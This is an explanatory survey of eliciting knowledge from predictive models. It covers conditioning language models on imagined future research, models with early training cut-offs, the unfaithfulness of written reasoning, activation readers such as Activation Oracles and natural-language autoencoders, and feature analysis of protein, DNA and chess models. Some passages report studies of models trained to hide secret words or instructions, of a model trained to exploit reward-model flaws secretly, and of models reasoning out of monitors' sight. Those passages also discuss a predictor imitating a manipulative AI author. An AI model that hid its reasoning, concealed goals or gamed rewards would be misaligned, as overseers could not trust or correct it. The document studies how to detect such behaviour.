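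Another approach is to ask for a document from the future, when researchers might have solved the problem. A model that has seen only past documents may treat the date as fake, since a page dated 2050 in a data set from 2022 was most likely made up. Hubinger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 often rated newspaper excerpts as inauthentic if they carried dates after 2022, though it had accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. Training on documents in order of date might help, since the model would then always predict later text from earlier text.

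The difficulty that worries them most is that an impressive enough document may look like the work of an AI. A superb chess game from 1990 was almost certainly the work of exceptional human players, while an equally strong game from 2022 almost certainly came from a computer. The same applies to research. Suppose that one paper in a thousand has an AI author, and that a paper as good as the one in the prompt comes from one human paper in a million but one AI paper in a hundred. Bayes' rule then gives

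odds of an AI author = (1/999) × (1/100)/(1/1,000,000) ≈ 10,

so the predictor should put the chance of an AI author at about 91%. It will continue the paper as that AI would. GPT-3.5 provided a mild example when it finished an article on the future of AI with the statement that an AI writer had written it.

Predicting what an imagined AI would write is harmless if that AI is helpful. If the most likely author is a powerful system that aims to manipulate its readers, the predictor will produce its best estimate of that system's manipulative text, although the predictor itself has no such aim. The quality of the prompt could therefore lead a reader to act on misleading advice.

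Hubinger and colleagues consider several remedies. The prompt can describe a world in which AI has stalled, for instance because a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, so that any good research must come from people. But if the predictor assigns a probability of one in a thousand to a deceptive superintelligence already existing, and such a system could fake any document, then any less probable context is more likely to be fake than real. Developers can remove AI-written text from the training data, but they might miss some, and a capable AI could get people to write what it wanted. Developers can also run many short research projects in parallel, each of which is more probable than one long project. Feeding the results of one into the next loses that advantage, because a sudden accumulation of advanced research suggests an unusual author.

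Their fallback is to ask only for what people might plausibly have written, perhaps with more time or better cooperation. They think conditioning can obtain this safely, but that results beyond any conceivable human society need another method. They also considered accepting only proofs that a computer can check, but objected that almost nothing people want from a powerful AI has that form. Work in mathematics in 2026 suggests that this approach is more useful there than they expected, but their objection still holds in other subjects.

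They also suggest training only on text old enough that no AI could have written any of it. This should make the predictor less useful, because it leaves out most of what people have since learned. Researchers have now built such models, mostly for other reasons.

### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

Researchers can test a predictor trained on everything up to a certain date by asking it about later discoveries. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a demanding version of this test, in which a model trained on nothing later than 1911 has to arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

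Ordinary models are unsuitable for this because their training text includes the outcome. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a model with 20 billion weights had to decide which of two theories reinterpreted the evidence, as Einstein's relativity did with Lorentz's work on the aether. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials when the prompt used the real names, but in only 48% when the prompt disguised them, about the 50% expected from guessing. The test covers only five episodes, two of them invented, but the difference suggests that the model was recognizing the names rather than judging the theories.

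As of April 2026, the largest model with an early cut-off is talkie, which has 13 billion weights. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Other models with early cut-offs include *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a family of Polish models whose training text stops before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a model of classical Chinese.

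Talkie illustrates the imitation limit. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie's answers cast doubt on a second world war and describe 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. That is a fair prediction of what somebody in 1930 would have written about 2026, but we can't tell from the answer alone whether it is also the best forecast that the model's representations could support.

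Some of talkie's other results do go beyond its sources. Levine and colleagues showed it several short programs in Python, a language from around 1990, and asked it to write new ones. It solved a few of the problems within 100 attempts. One prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Its training text didn't contain the answer, so it must have used some general grasp of how to reverse an operation. However, all of its correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples, and models of the same design trained on the modern web did far better.

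The results in physics are more limited. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes a model that Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea of light quanta. It did not develop the idea, and most of its answers imitated the style of old physics without explaining the observations.

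Neither the successes nor the failures are strong evidence yet. Later text leaks into the training data through wrong dates and modern introductions to old books. Talkie can produce facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany, so a correct "prediction" from it might come from leaked text. The failures are hard to interpret because the models are weak. Old books have to go through text-recognition software, and Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on its raw output learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, or 70% after some simple cleaning. A model that can barely write one line of code was unlikely to discover general relativity. The experiment will be more informative with larger models and cleaner text.

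There is also evidence that modern models can predict discoveries published after their training. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, fine-tuned models to propose chemical formulas with particular properties and DNA changes with particular effects. They counted an output as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result published after the model's cut-off. The models made some discoveries, and made more when a larger share of their training facts appeared only once. The paper's explanation is that many such facts in the training data indicate many more outside it, so a predictor trained on that data puts more probability on new statements.

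The same theory gives the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods among the model's plausible new statements. If these statements are true with average probability γ, the ratio is γ/(1 − γ), which is one to one if γ is a half and one to nine if γ is a tenth. A well-calibrated predictor can therefore provide facts found in none of its sources, but it also produces errors that read just as well, and someone needs another way to tell them apart.

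### Written reasoning

People often get better answers from a language model by having it write out its working first. Each step becomes part of the context for the next, so the model can spread a long calculation over many passes through the network. Readers may be tempted to treat the working as an account of how the model reached its answer, because it looks like one.

A model's written reasoning describes, at best, part of the computation behind its answer. A network performs billions of operations for each token, and the token records only their outcome. Ordinary text prediction rewards written reasoning that resembles what people write, and reinforcement learning on final answers rewards reasoning that leads to the right result. Neither requires the reasoning to describe the network's internal operations. Similarly, a student who remembers the answer to a textbook problem can still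 write out the standard method above it. Hubinger and colleagues add that a predictor's written reasoning is only as trustworthy as the reasoner it imitates.

Even words that seem to show a change of mind can be misleading. The trained model in Zhang and colleagues' experiments wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution, compared with 0.3 for the base model. Inserting such words into the base model's solutions by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the trained model's choices. Much of that benefit evidently came from deciding when to reconsider and what to do next, and the word itself doesn't show those decisions.

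The gap seems to be growing. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. A November 2026 OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues found that the ability to reason without writing the steps down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Better predictors can thus do more of their reasoning between one word and the next, where only a method that reads the network's internal states could find it.

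## Training a second model to read the first one's internal states

A language model's internal states are vectors, or lists of numbers, called activations. For each token, every layer of the network passes an activation to the next layer. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights used in several experiments below, an activation has 4,096 numbers, and each token has one at each of 36 layers. Anyone running the model can record activations, but a person can't interpret them just by looking. A reader is a program that takes activations as input and returns something a person can understand. Readers range from probes, which answer one fixed question, to language models that answer any question put to them in words.

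### Probes

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation h by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(yes | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

To build a probe for "Is this text about mathematics?", a researcher collects texts with known answers and uses a training program to find the weights w and the constant b. For Qwen3-8B, w and b together contain 4,097 numbers, or about 65,000 bits. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, fitted such probes for nine properties of text on each of four models. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The mathematics probes scored 1.0 on every model, and the emotion probes scored between 0.81 and 0.88.

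People choose the question and the labels in advance, as with the Othello probes, and each new question needs a new probe. To handle a question that nobody prepared for, a model that reads internal states has to understand the question.

### LatentQA and Activation Oracles

In 2024 two methods, Patchscopes and SelfIE, used an ordinary language model as the reader. They inserted an activation into a prompt where a word would normally go and let the model continue. Later that year Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt trained a model for this task, which they called LatentQA. They gave an assistant instructions, such as to behave like a pirate, and recorded its activations during a conversation. They then trained a second model to answer questions like "What is the assistant's tone?" from the activations, using the instructions to determine the right answers.

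In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained readers of this kind on more varied tasks. An Activation Oracle answers questions about another model's activations, not about the world in general. The model under study, called the target, processes a text, and the researchers record its activations for one token or a run of tokens. They record these a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the network in training, and halfway through in the tests.

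The reader gets a separate prompt, such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", with one question mark as a placeholder for each activation. After the reader's second layer, a program changes the reader's own vector h at each placeholder by adding the recorded activation v, rescaled to the length of h:

h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|.

For example, if h is (10, 0) and v is (3, 4), then v has length 5 and h′ is (10, 0) + 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (16, 8). Only the direction of v affects the result, so activations from different layers are all added at the same scale. The reader then writes its answer one token at a time, as usual.

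The reader model is a copy of the target model plus an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Training changes only the adapter. The training data contains about a million examples, or 65 million tokens, across three tasks. In the first, the reader model answers LatentQA's questions about hidden instructions. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification datasets, such as whether a statement is true. In the third, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the ones whose internal states were recorded. This third task needs no human labels, so any text can supply examples. Training the reader model for Qwen3-8B took ten hours on one graphics processor.

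Karvonen and colleagues mainly tested whether the reader could find information that the text did not contain. They used 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had trained to play a version of Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The reader was trained only on activations from the original Gemma model, yet it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internal states. In a second test, a model followed instructions that it had received in code and was trained not to reveal. The reader identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the earlier methods. In a third test, the reader had to identify which gender a model had learned to assume for its user. The best method that did not use internal states was to begin the user's next message with words like "The secret is…" and have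 the model complete it. The reader matched or beat this method on two of the three tests.

The readers also worked on differences between activations. Karvonen and colleagues took models trained to give bad advice on subjects such as finance and subtracted the original model's activations from theirs on the same text. An automated investigator using the reader's descriptions scored 2 out of 5, which meant it could identify the subject of the bad advice. A specialised method that needed tuning for each task scored the same.

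The hardest test used 100 invented people, each with six facts such as a favourite food. The researchers trained models on biographies of these people, then recorded activations while the models processed only "My name is" and the person's name. Readers for the open models gave the right fact about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without reader training. The reader for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The open models could answer more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people when asked directly, so their readers missed most of the facts the models had learned. Those facts may not have been in the activations, since even linear probes were right only 25% of the time on a similar dataset. A model can store somebody's favourite food in its weights and retrieve it only when a question calls for it, in which case the activations for the name alone would not contain it.

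### Describing a state without a question

Training a question-answering reader requires examples whose answers somebody already knows. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by having two models translate an activation into English and back. The verbalizer, a copy of the target, writes a description z of an activation h. The reconstructor, a copy of the target's earlier layers, turns z back into a vector. Training reduces the squared distance between the two vectors,

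|h − reconstruction(z)|².

The formula doesn't require z to be readable, and some early runs produced garbled text. The team therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude and added a penalty for drifting from that style. They scored each pair of models by the fraction of variance it explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. For three Claude models, the score was 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

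The descriptions don't depend on anyone asking a question, so they can reveal things nobody thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. Descriptions of its internal states mentioned Russian long before the reply, as if the user's first language were Russian. This led the team to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. However, the reader must do much of the work of finding the relevant information in the output, which can be 500 tokens for a single activation.

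The descriptions also contain many false details, and more training did not reduce the rate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the training objective allows this. A description succeeds if the reconstructor can tell from it which activation to produce, just as a shelf mark can identify a book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested one published pair, using the reconstructor in place of a human judge. A true description scored better than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but better than a version of itself with one false claim only 60.2% of the time. The second result comes from just 35 comparisons and is only 1.5 standard errors above chance, so it is not good evidence that the reconstructor can detect a single false claim.

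The descriptions are still connected to what the model does. When Claude was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions into vectors and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then switched to a rhyme about a mouse roughly half the time. This result is evidence about the main theme of a description but doesn't show whether its details are accurate.

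### The model's knowledge or the reader's

A capable reader model can give a correct answer that the target model does not represent. Researchers have developed three ways to check probes for this, which one example can illustrate. Suppose someone wants to know whether a model represents which towns are on the coast. They record its activations on many sentences about 64 towns, half of them coastal. They then train two readers, a linear probe and a larger neural network, on some of the sentences and test them on others. The linear probe is right 95% of the time and the larger network 97%.

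In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed comparing such results with a control task. The researcher tosses a coin to label each town, keeps that label in every sentence, and trains the same kinds of reader to predict it. The model can't represent the coin tosses, so a reader can succeed only by recognising each town and memorising its label. Suppose the linear probe is right 60% of the time on the control task and the larger network 94%. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, which here is 35 points for the linear probe and 3 for the network. The network's 97% on the real task is therefore weak evidence that the model represents whether a town is on the coast, because the network does nearly as well on random labels.

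Elena Voita and Ivan Titov's method, from 2020, also takes into account how many examples a reader needs. Imagine sending the 64 labels to a colleague who already has the activations. Sent plainly, they cost 64 bits. It is cheaper to send the first 8 labels plainly, train a probe on them, and use its predictions to compress the next batch, retraining as more labels arrive. Each of these labels costs as many bits as the probe's log loss on it. If the probe gives the true labels a probability of 0.7 for the next 8 towns, 0.85 for the 16 after that and 0.95 for the last 32, the total is

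8 + 8 × 0.51 + 16 × 0.23 + 32 × 0.07 ≈ 18 bits.

When the labels are assigned by coin toss, earlier towns' labels don't help predict later ones, so encoding them takes at least 64 bits with any reader. The 46-bit reduction indicates that the model had already separated the towns in a way that tracks the coast, since the reader needed only a few examples to pick out the distinction.

Also in 2020, Yilun Xu and colleagues built the reader's limits into the definition of information. For a family V of readers, the usable information that activations X provide about labels Y is

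I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y) is the lowest average log loss that any reader in V can reach without the activations, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can reach with them. Half the towns are coastal, so the first term is 1 bit. If the best linear probe has a loss of 0.2 bits, the usable information is 0.8 bits. Ordinary information theory puts no limit on the reader, so by its measure the product of two large primes contains complete information about both, however hard they are to find. Usable information depends on which readers V includes, and a more powerful family may find more because its members do more of the work.

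A language model reading the activations can pass all three tests even if the target represents nothing about coasts. It only has to identify the name "Brighton" in the activation, because it learned in its own training that Brighton is by the sea. Suppose its loss is 0.05 bits per town, which makes the usable information 0.95 bits. If its loss is also 0.05 bits when it is given only the town's name, the activation provided no more usable information than the name. A better test uses invented towns and trains only the target on facts about them. A reader given only the names then has a loss of 1 bit per town. If its loss is 0.6 bits with the activations, the 0.4-bit reduction must have come from the target.

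Karvonen and colleagues adapted the test with invented people, which follows the same logic, from earlier work in which LatentQA readers did not score significantly better than chance. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested whether the input text alone could explain a reader's answers. It trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary language model, which answered without seeing any activations. That model did as well as the reader on half of the Patchscopes tasks, and the input text could partly explain the results on the rest. Those tasks are therefore weak evidence of what the target knows beyond its input. The 14% and 35% scores on invented people are lower, but they are better evidence because neither the text nor the reader's weights contained the facts.

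Subtracting activations also helps because it cancels out much of what comes from the text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers to the differences between Taboo models and their originals, and recovered the secret word for most of the models. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the same user message to three Taboo models built on the same original, so the text can't explain any differences in the words a reader finds in their activations.

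One of Anthropic's results is harder to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned about flaws in reward models from fabricated documents and had then been trained to exploit those flaws secretly. Investigating agents with a Natural Language Autoencoder could find the root of the behaviour without access to the training data, and some of the autoencoder's descriptions named the fictitious Oxford study behind it. But the verbalizer, the part that writes the descriptions, was made from a copy of the same deceptive model. It had therefore also learned what the documents said, and the activations may only have cued it to recall them. This matters little to an auditor who wants to know what the model learned, but it makes the result much weaker evidence about what a particular activation contains than a result from a verbalizer that never saw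 the documents.

### Blind spots and false confidence

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an Activation Oracle on a model's activations made it worse at reading that model. They trained oracles on Taboo versions of Qwen3-8B, each with its own secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon". On the models that gave hints most readily, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret word did so 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret word 35%. These scores are much higher than Karvonen and colleagues' 21%, probably in part because these models were trained only on the game, while 90% of the earlier models' training data was ordinary chat. For models that learned to refuse instead of hinting, all the oracles did worse and the differences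 were smaller.

Bersia and Gaintseva could still read the secret word from the failed oracles' own activations with a linear probe, so the information had reached them. They traced the failure to the later layers, where the oracles prepare their answers. Plausibly, the oracles learned to treat the secret word as background because it influenced every activation in training but was almost never the right answer. The oracles had all of Qwen's general ability with language and still failed to put the secret word into their answers.

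*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested whether oracles can tell when they are right. The four oracles tested had 8 to 27 billion weights and named the secret word in 17% to 65% of cases. When asked for their confidence from 0 to 100, all four gave numbers that were useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. One oracle gave 100% to both a right answer and a wrong one about the secret word "blue". Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often each answer came back worked much better, giving 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

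The oracles did best when they chose from a list of the 20 possible words, which more than doubled the accuracy of some oracles. When they answered in free text, vague words such as "secret" took probability away from the right word. The list therefore helps an oracle express something it has already partly read. It also supplies part of the answer, because choosing among 20 words takes only about 4.3 bits of information. An auditor who doesn't know what a model might be hiding has no such list. Accuracy also depended on the layer. One oracle was right 6% of the time with activations from halfway through the target model and 41% of the time with activations from three quarters of the way through, so a failed reading at one layer is poor evidence that the model lacks the information.

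### How much of the ability is the reader's own

An Activation Oracle can discuss pirates, finance and board games because the model it was copied from had learned about them by predicting text. Training on 65 million tokens could not have taught it all this. Training the adapter mostly teaches the copy to accept activations as input and answer questions about them. A common type of adapter adds two narrow tables of numbers to each large table of weights. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, two tables of 4,096 by 64 add about 3%. The earlier measure of program length doesn't count a copy of the predictor, so only the adapter adds to the length. At 3% of an 8-billion-weight model, the adapter would take about 4 billion bits, far more than any prompt. This is only an upper limit, since the adapter's training data take about a quarter as many bits even before compression.

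Activation Oracles are therefore consistent with the whole-system claim but don't support the translator claim. They can't test whether translation requires general intelligence, because the reader is always about as general as the model it reads. Readers that are smaller than the target model or from a different model family provide a better test.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) presents readers of both kinds. An adapter converts the target's activations into vectors that the reader can process like words, so the two models need not have the same design. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights could read activations from a Yi model with 34 billion, and its answers were closer to the reference answers than when it read smaller models. Qwen models of several sizes also read Llama-3.1-8B. The smallest, with 0.6 billion weights, scored 0.250 on word overlap with the reference answers,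 while one with 14 billion weights, about 23 times as large, scored 0.309.

Some of this success doesn't come from reading the activations. When the researchers removed them, a trained reader still did fairly well on classification, apparently because it had learned what answers usually look like. It did much worse on facts and summaries, which depend on the particular text. The questions were also simple, and could be answered from the text of passages of at most 64 tokens. Still, a model with 0.6 billion weights, which is far from competent at most intellectual tasks, scored about four fifths as high as the larger reader. Putting an activation into words evidently doesn't require general intelligence when the question is simple. The experiment doesn't cover questions that require a long explanation suited to a particular person.

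A more capable model can be worse at reading another model's activations when the two don't share an internal format. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe what triggers a given feature, or direction, in Llama-3.1-8B's activations. A judge compared their descriptions with reference labels. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 on its own features, while Llama-3.1-70B scored 64, or 74 when the team first fitted a linear map between the two models' activations. On complete activations, which none of the models had been trained to describe, the smaller model scored 50. The larger one scored 34 even with the map, below the 39 scored by a method that copied the label of the most similar training example.

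Llama-3-8B, a model closely related to the target, scored 77 on the same features, so the advantage doesn't depend on a model reading its own internal states. A shared format for internal states explains both this score and the results that Li and colleagues take as evidence that models have privileged access to their own internals.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question more broadly whether language models can examine their own states. In one experiment, a model learns from examples to predict labels that researchers computed from its activations. Singh and colleagues matched its accuracy with simple probes given only the input words, before any layer had processed them. In another experiment, models report whether somebody has altered their activations. When the researchers instead used an unusual prompt to push a model towards a concept, it often reported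 an alteration that had not happened. The models may therefore be detecting that something is odd rather than monitoring their internal states. These tests did not involve Activation Oracles, but they show why an accurate report does not establish introspection. An accurate reader would still be useful for extracting answers even if it did not introspect.

Some evidence suggests that access to a model's internal states helps with judging what the model did. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own conversations in a separate role, such as whether it had lied or cheated on a task. On the same scale as the probes, where 0.5 is chance, the trained model scored 0.907 and an Activation Oracle scored 0.796. Two larger outside models, trained on the same data but given only the text of the conversations, scored 0.684 and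 0.647. The lack of access may not explain the whole gap, because another outside model scored 0.828 from the text alone without this training.

If a shared format matters more than the reader's intelligence, we need to know how hard it is to create one. Kim and colleagues found it fairly easy for some language models. They connected four models from different developers to a common format, then added a fifth, OLMo, by training only a linear map in each direction on unlabelled text. Probes fitted to the first four worked almost as well on OLMo, with an average score of 0.959 compared with 0.966. But the team had first screened candidate models for compatibility. Those that passed could match at least 90% of texts to a reference model's activations, while those that failed could match no more than 5%. All of these models had also learned from human text, so the team could line up their activations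 by giving them the same sentences. A predictor trained on radar images can't process a sentence, so its builders would have to find another way to connect its states to words.

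## Reading models that contain no language

A predictor trained on text has learned how words relate to the world, and both prompts and language-model readers depend on this. Models of proteins, DNA or chess have learned nothing about words. A protein model's vocabulary, for example, is the twenty amino acids found in proteins, so nobody can ask it "What does this protein do?" and it couldn't reply in English. The translator has to get its knowledge of English, and of what people want to know, from outside the predictor. Any broad competence that translation needs should therefore be easier to see with these models than with a language model, where it is mixed with everything else the model has learned.

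### Splitting activations into features

Before people can label a model's internal variables, they have to find them. A neuron, one of the numbers in an activation, often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few items from a long dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each d is a fixed direction, each f measures how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. Training penalises errors in the sum. It also either penalises large values of f or allows only a fixed number to be above zero, so nearly all are zero for any one input. Researchers call the dictionary items features and hope that each stands for one thing a person could name. But training uses no names, so the features are numbered but not labelled.

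### Matching features to known labels

*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) applied this method to ESM-2, a model trained to predict hidden amino acids in natural proteins. Simon and Zou used a small version with 8 million weights and expanded the 320 numbers at each of its six layers into 10,240 features. A program compared where each feature was active with where each of 433 labels applied. The labels came from Swiss-Prot, a database whose reviewed entries record, for example, which stretches of a protein bind a metal or belong to a known structure.

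The comparison used the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of a feature's activity that falls where the label applies, with recall R, the share of the labelled material that the feature finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Even this took some human judgement. One feature is active at only two positions in a type of protein region hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was perfect, but it was active on only 1.1% of the labelled amino acids, which gives an F1 of about 0.02. Simon and Zou decided to count a region as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raised the feature's F1 to 1.

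By this measure, up to 2,548 features in a single layer matched a label with an F1 above 0.5, covering 143 labels, compared with at most 46 neurons in a layer, covering 15 labels. When the researchers shuffled the model's weights, no feature matched a biological label, although hundreds still matched single amino acids. The biological matches therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned in training. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) made the same comparison with a version of ESM-2 with 3 billion weights. Its features matched 233 of 476 labels, compared with 72 to 95 for the small version. The larger model apparently represents more of the things that biologists have named, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would suggest, but more than half the labels still had no match.

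In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues started from concepts and looked for features that matched them. The larger version of Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and learned to predict the next letter of DNA from 9.3 trillion letters, drawn from all the main branches of life. Mukherjee's *contrastive feature search* explains the method using coding regions, the parts of DNA that specify proteins. A program records the values of 32,768 features at each of 100,000 letters. For each feature, it subtracts the average over the non-coding letters from the average over the coding letters, then keeps the ten or so features with the largest differences. Suppose the DNA comes from a bacterium, and a feature for bacterial DNA averages 5.0 in coding regions and 4.9 elsewhere, while another feature averages 0.8 and 0.1. The bacterial feature is much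 more active, but its difference is only 0.1, compared with 0.7 for the other feature, so the program ranks the other feature higher.

Brixi and colleagues found features for coding regions and for the boundaries between exons, the parts of a gene that a cell keeps when it makes a protein, and introns, the parts it cuts out. These features also marked exons and introns in the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data. Another feature was active on prophages, stretches of virus DNA that have become part of a bacterium's genome. It was also active on the snippets of virus DNA that bacteria store as part of their immune defences, even after the researchers scrambled the snippets' letters. They take this as a sign that Evo 2 associates such snippets with viruses and has not just memorised virus sequences. But a scrambled snippet isn't virus DNA, so "prophage" is only an approximate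 translation of the feature.

Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. It was active in the right places in some genomes, but noisy or active in the wrong places in others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.636. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored about 0.79. The autoencoder also doesn't always make the model easier to interpret. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* reports that features were more interpretable than Evo 2's raw activations in 42 of 55 tests based on labels for the human genome.

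None of these translators is intelligent. To answer "Does this stretch of DNA specify a protein?", a tiny program needs only a feature's number, a threshold and a label. Producing the labels took intelligence and a lot of work, but biologists had already done this for other purposes.

### Features that match nothing known

Swiss-Prot's labels covered fewer than one in five of ESM-2's features. The others are hard to describe because, as Mukherjee points out, neither a language model nor a very experienced biologist can tell what a feature means just from the letters where it is active. For each of 1,200 features, Simon and Zou therefore gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a table of proteins with their Swiss-Prot records, the feature's highest activity in each protein, and the amino acids where it was active. Claude wrote a description of the feature and then used it to predict the feature's activity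 in other proteins from their records. The median correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.72, so a typical description accounted for about half of the variation.

This tests whether a description picks out the right proteins, which it could do without identifying what the feature responds to. For example, if a feature responds to an unnamed shape that occurs mainly in bacteria from hot springs, the description "proteins from hot-spring bacteria" would score well without mentioning the shape.

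A feature with no matching label may also represent something already known. One feature that Claude described responds to a known shape, a kind of helix, that Swiss-Prot doesn't label. Swiss-Prot's labels also have gaps. A feature for a pattern called the Nudix box was strongly active in one protein where another database, InterPro, recorded the pattern but Swiss-Prot did not. Other unmatched features may be artifacts of the autoencoder or may represent undiscovered biology.

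Telling these apart takes expert work. When Lindsey and colleagues scanned their bacterial genomes with various DNA models, two or more models flagged 305 candidate prophages that were missing from the reference labels. The team reviewed each candidate by hand and judged 22 to be likely prophages and 92 to be possible ones. The other 191 showed only weak signs, were probably other kinds of mobile DNA, or were unlikely to be prophages.

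People can't review everything this way. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes an autoencoder with 16,384 features for a newer protein model, with values already computed for 6.8 billion proteins. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a standard database of short functional patterns in proteins had only about 350 entries in 2025. Many features represent things other than these patterns, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but experts probably won't examine most features for a long time. Searching by concept, as Brixi and colleagues did, doesn't help with these features because people can only search for concepts they already have.

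### A short formula for detecting Alzheimer's disease

In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire and the developer Prima Mente tried to learn something new from Pleiades, a biological prediction model with 7 billion weights. Prima Mente trained it on 1.9 trillion tokens representing human DNA and methylation, the chemical marks that cells attach to DNA. Training began with next-token prediction and continued with a reconstruction task. Goodfire describes the model as a black box with no natural language interface.

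Prima Mente had already built a classifier that used Pleiades' activations to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood. Its data came from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the researchers found out what the classifier relied on, by splitting the activations into features and tracing which ones affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, all strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to the disease.

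They then tried to replace the whole system with a short formula. They calculated seven statistics about fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements, and kept the 11 most consistently useful. The formula is a weighted sum of these, like a linear probe. Given one person with Alzheimer's and one without, from a separate group of 25 people, it had a 78% chance of ranking them correctly. Adding measures of methylation and cell type raised this to 84%, while methylation alone gave only 55%.

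The test group was too small for a firm comparison. The 95% confidence intervals overlap a good deal, at 56% to 95% for the length formula and 29% to 79% for methylation. Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how the data were collected rather than the disease.

The formula needs only 11 weights and a constant, so it is a very small translator for the question "Does this person have Alzheimer's?" It works on the blood data directly, without Pleiades. But to find it, the researchers had to recognise what the nine features were tracking and choose sensible statistics. They knew from earlier research that short fragments can be a sign of disease. They also knew that 167 letters, one of the lengths that stood out in Pleiades' activations, is about the amount of DNA associated with one of the protein spools that cells wind it around. Their result was easy to put into words because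 "fragment length" was already a human concept, and only its possible connection with Alzheimer's was new.

### Teaching grandmasters with puzzles

Concepts that people don't already have are harder to translate. The best-known attempt to convey such concepts used AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, not by predicting data, so it provides no evidence about what a predictor would model. But it is a good test of translation, because it plays better than any person and never saw a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many of its internal representations still correspond to human chess concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for representations that don't correspond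 to any human chess concept.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible sequences of moves. For a given position, the researchers compared the sequence it preferred with some that it rejected. They then looked for a vector v, with most of its entries zero, such that

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step,

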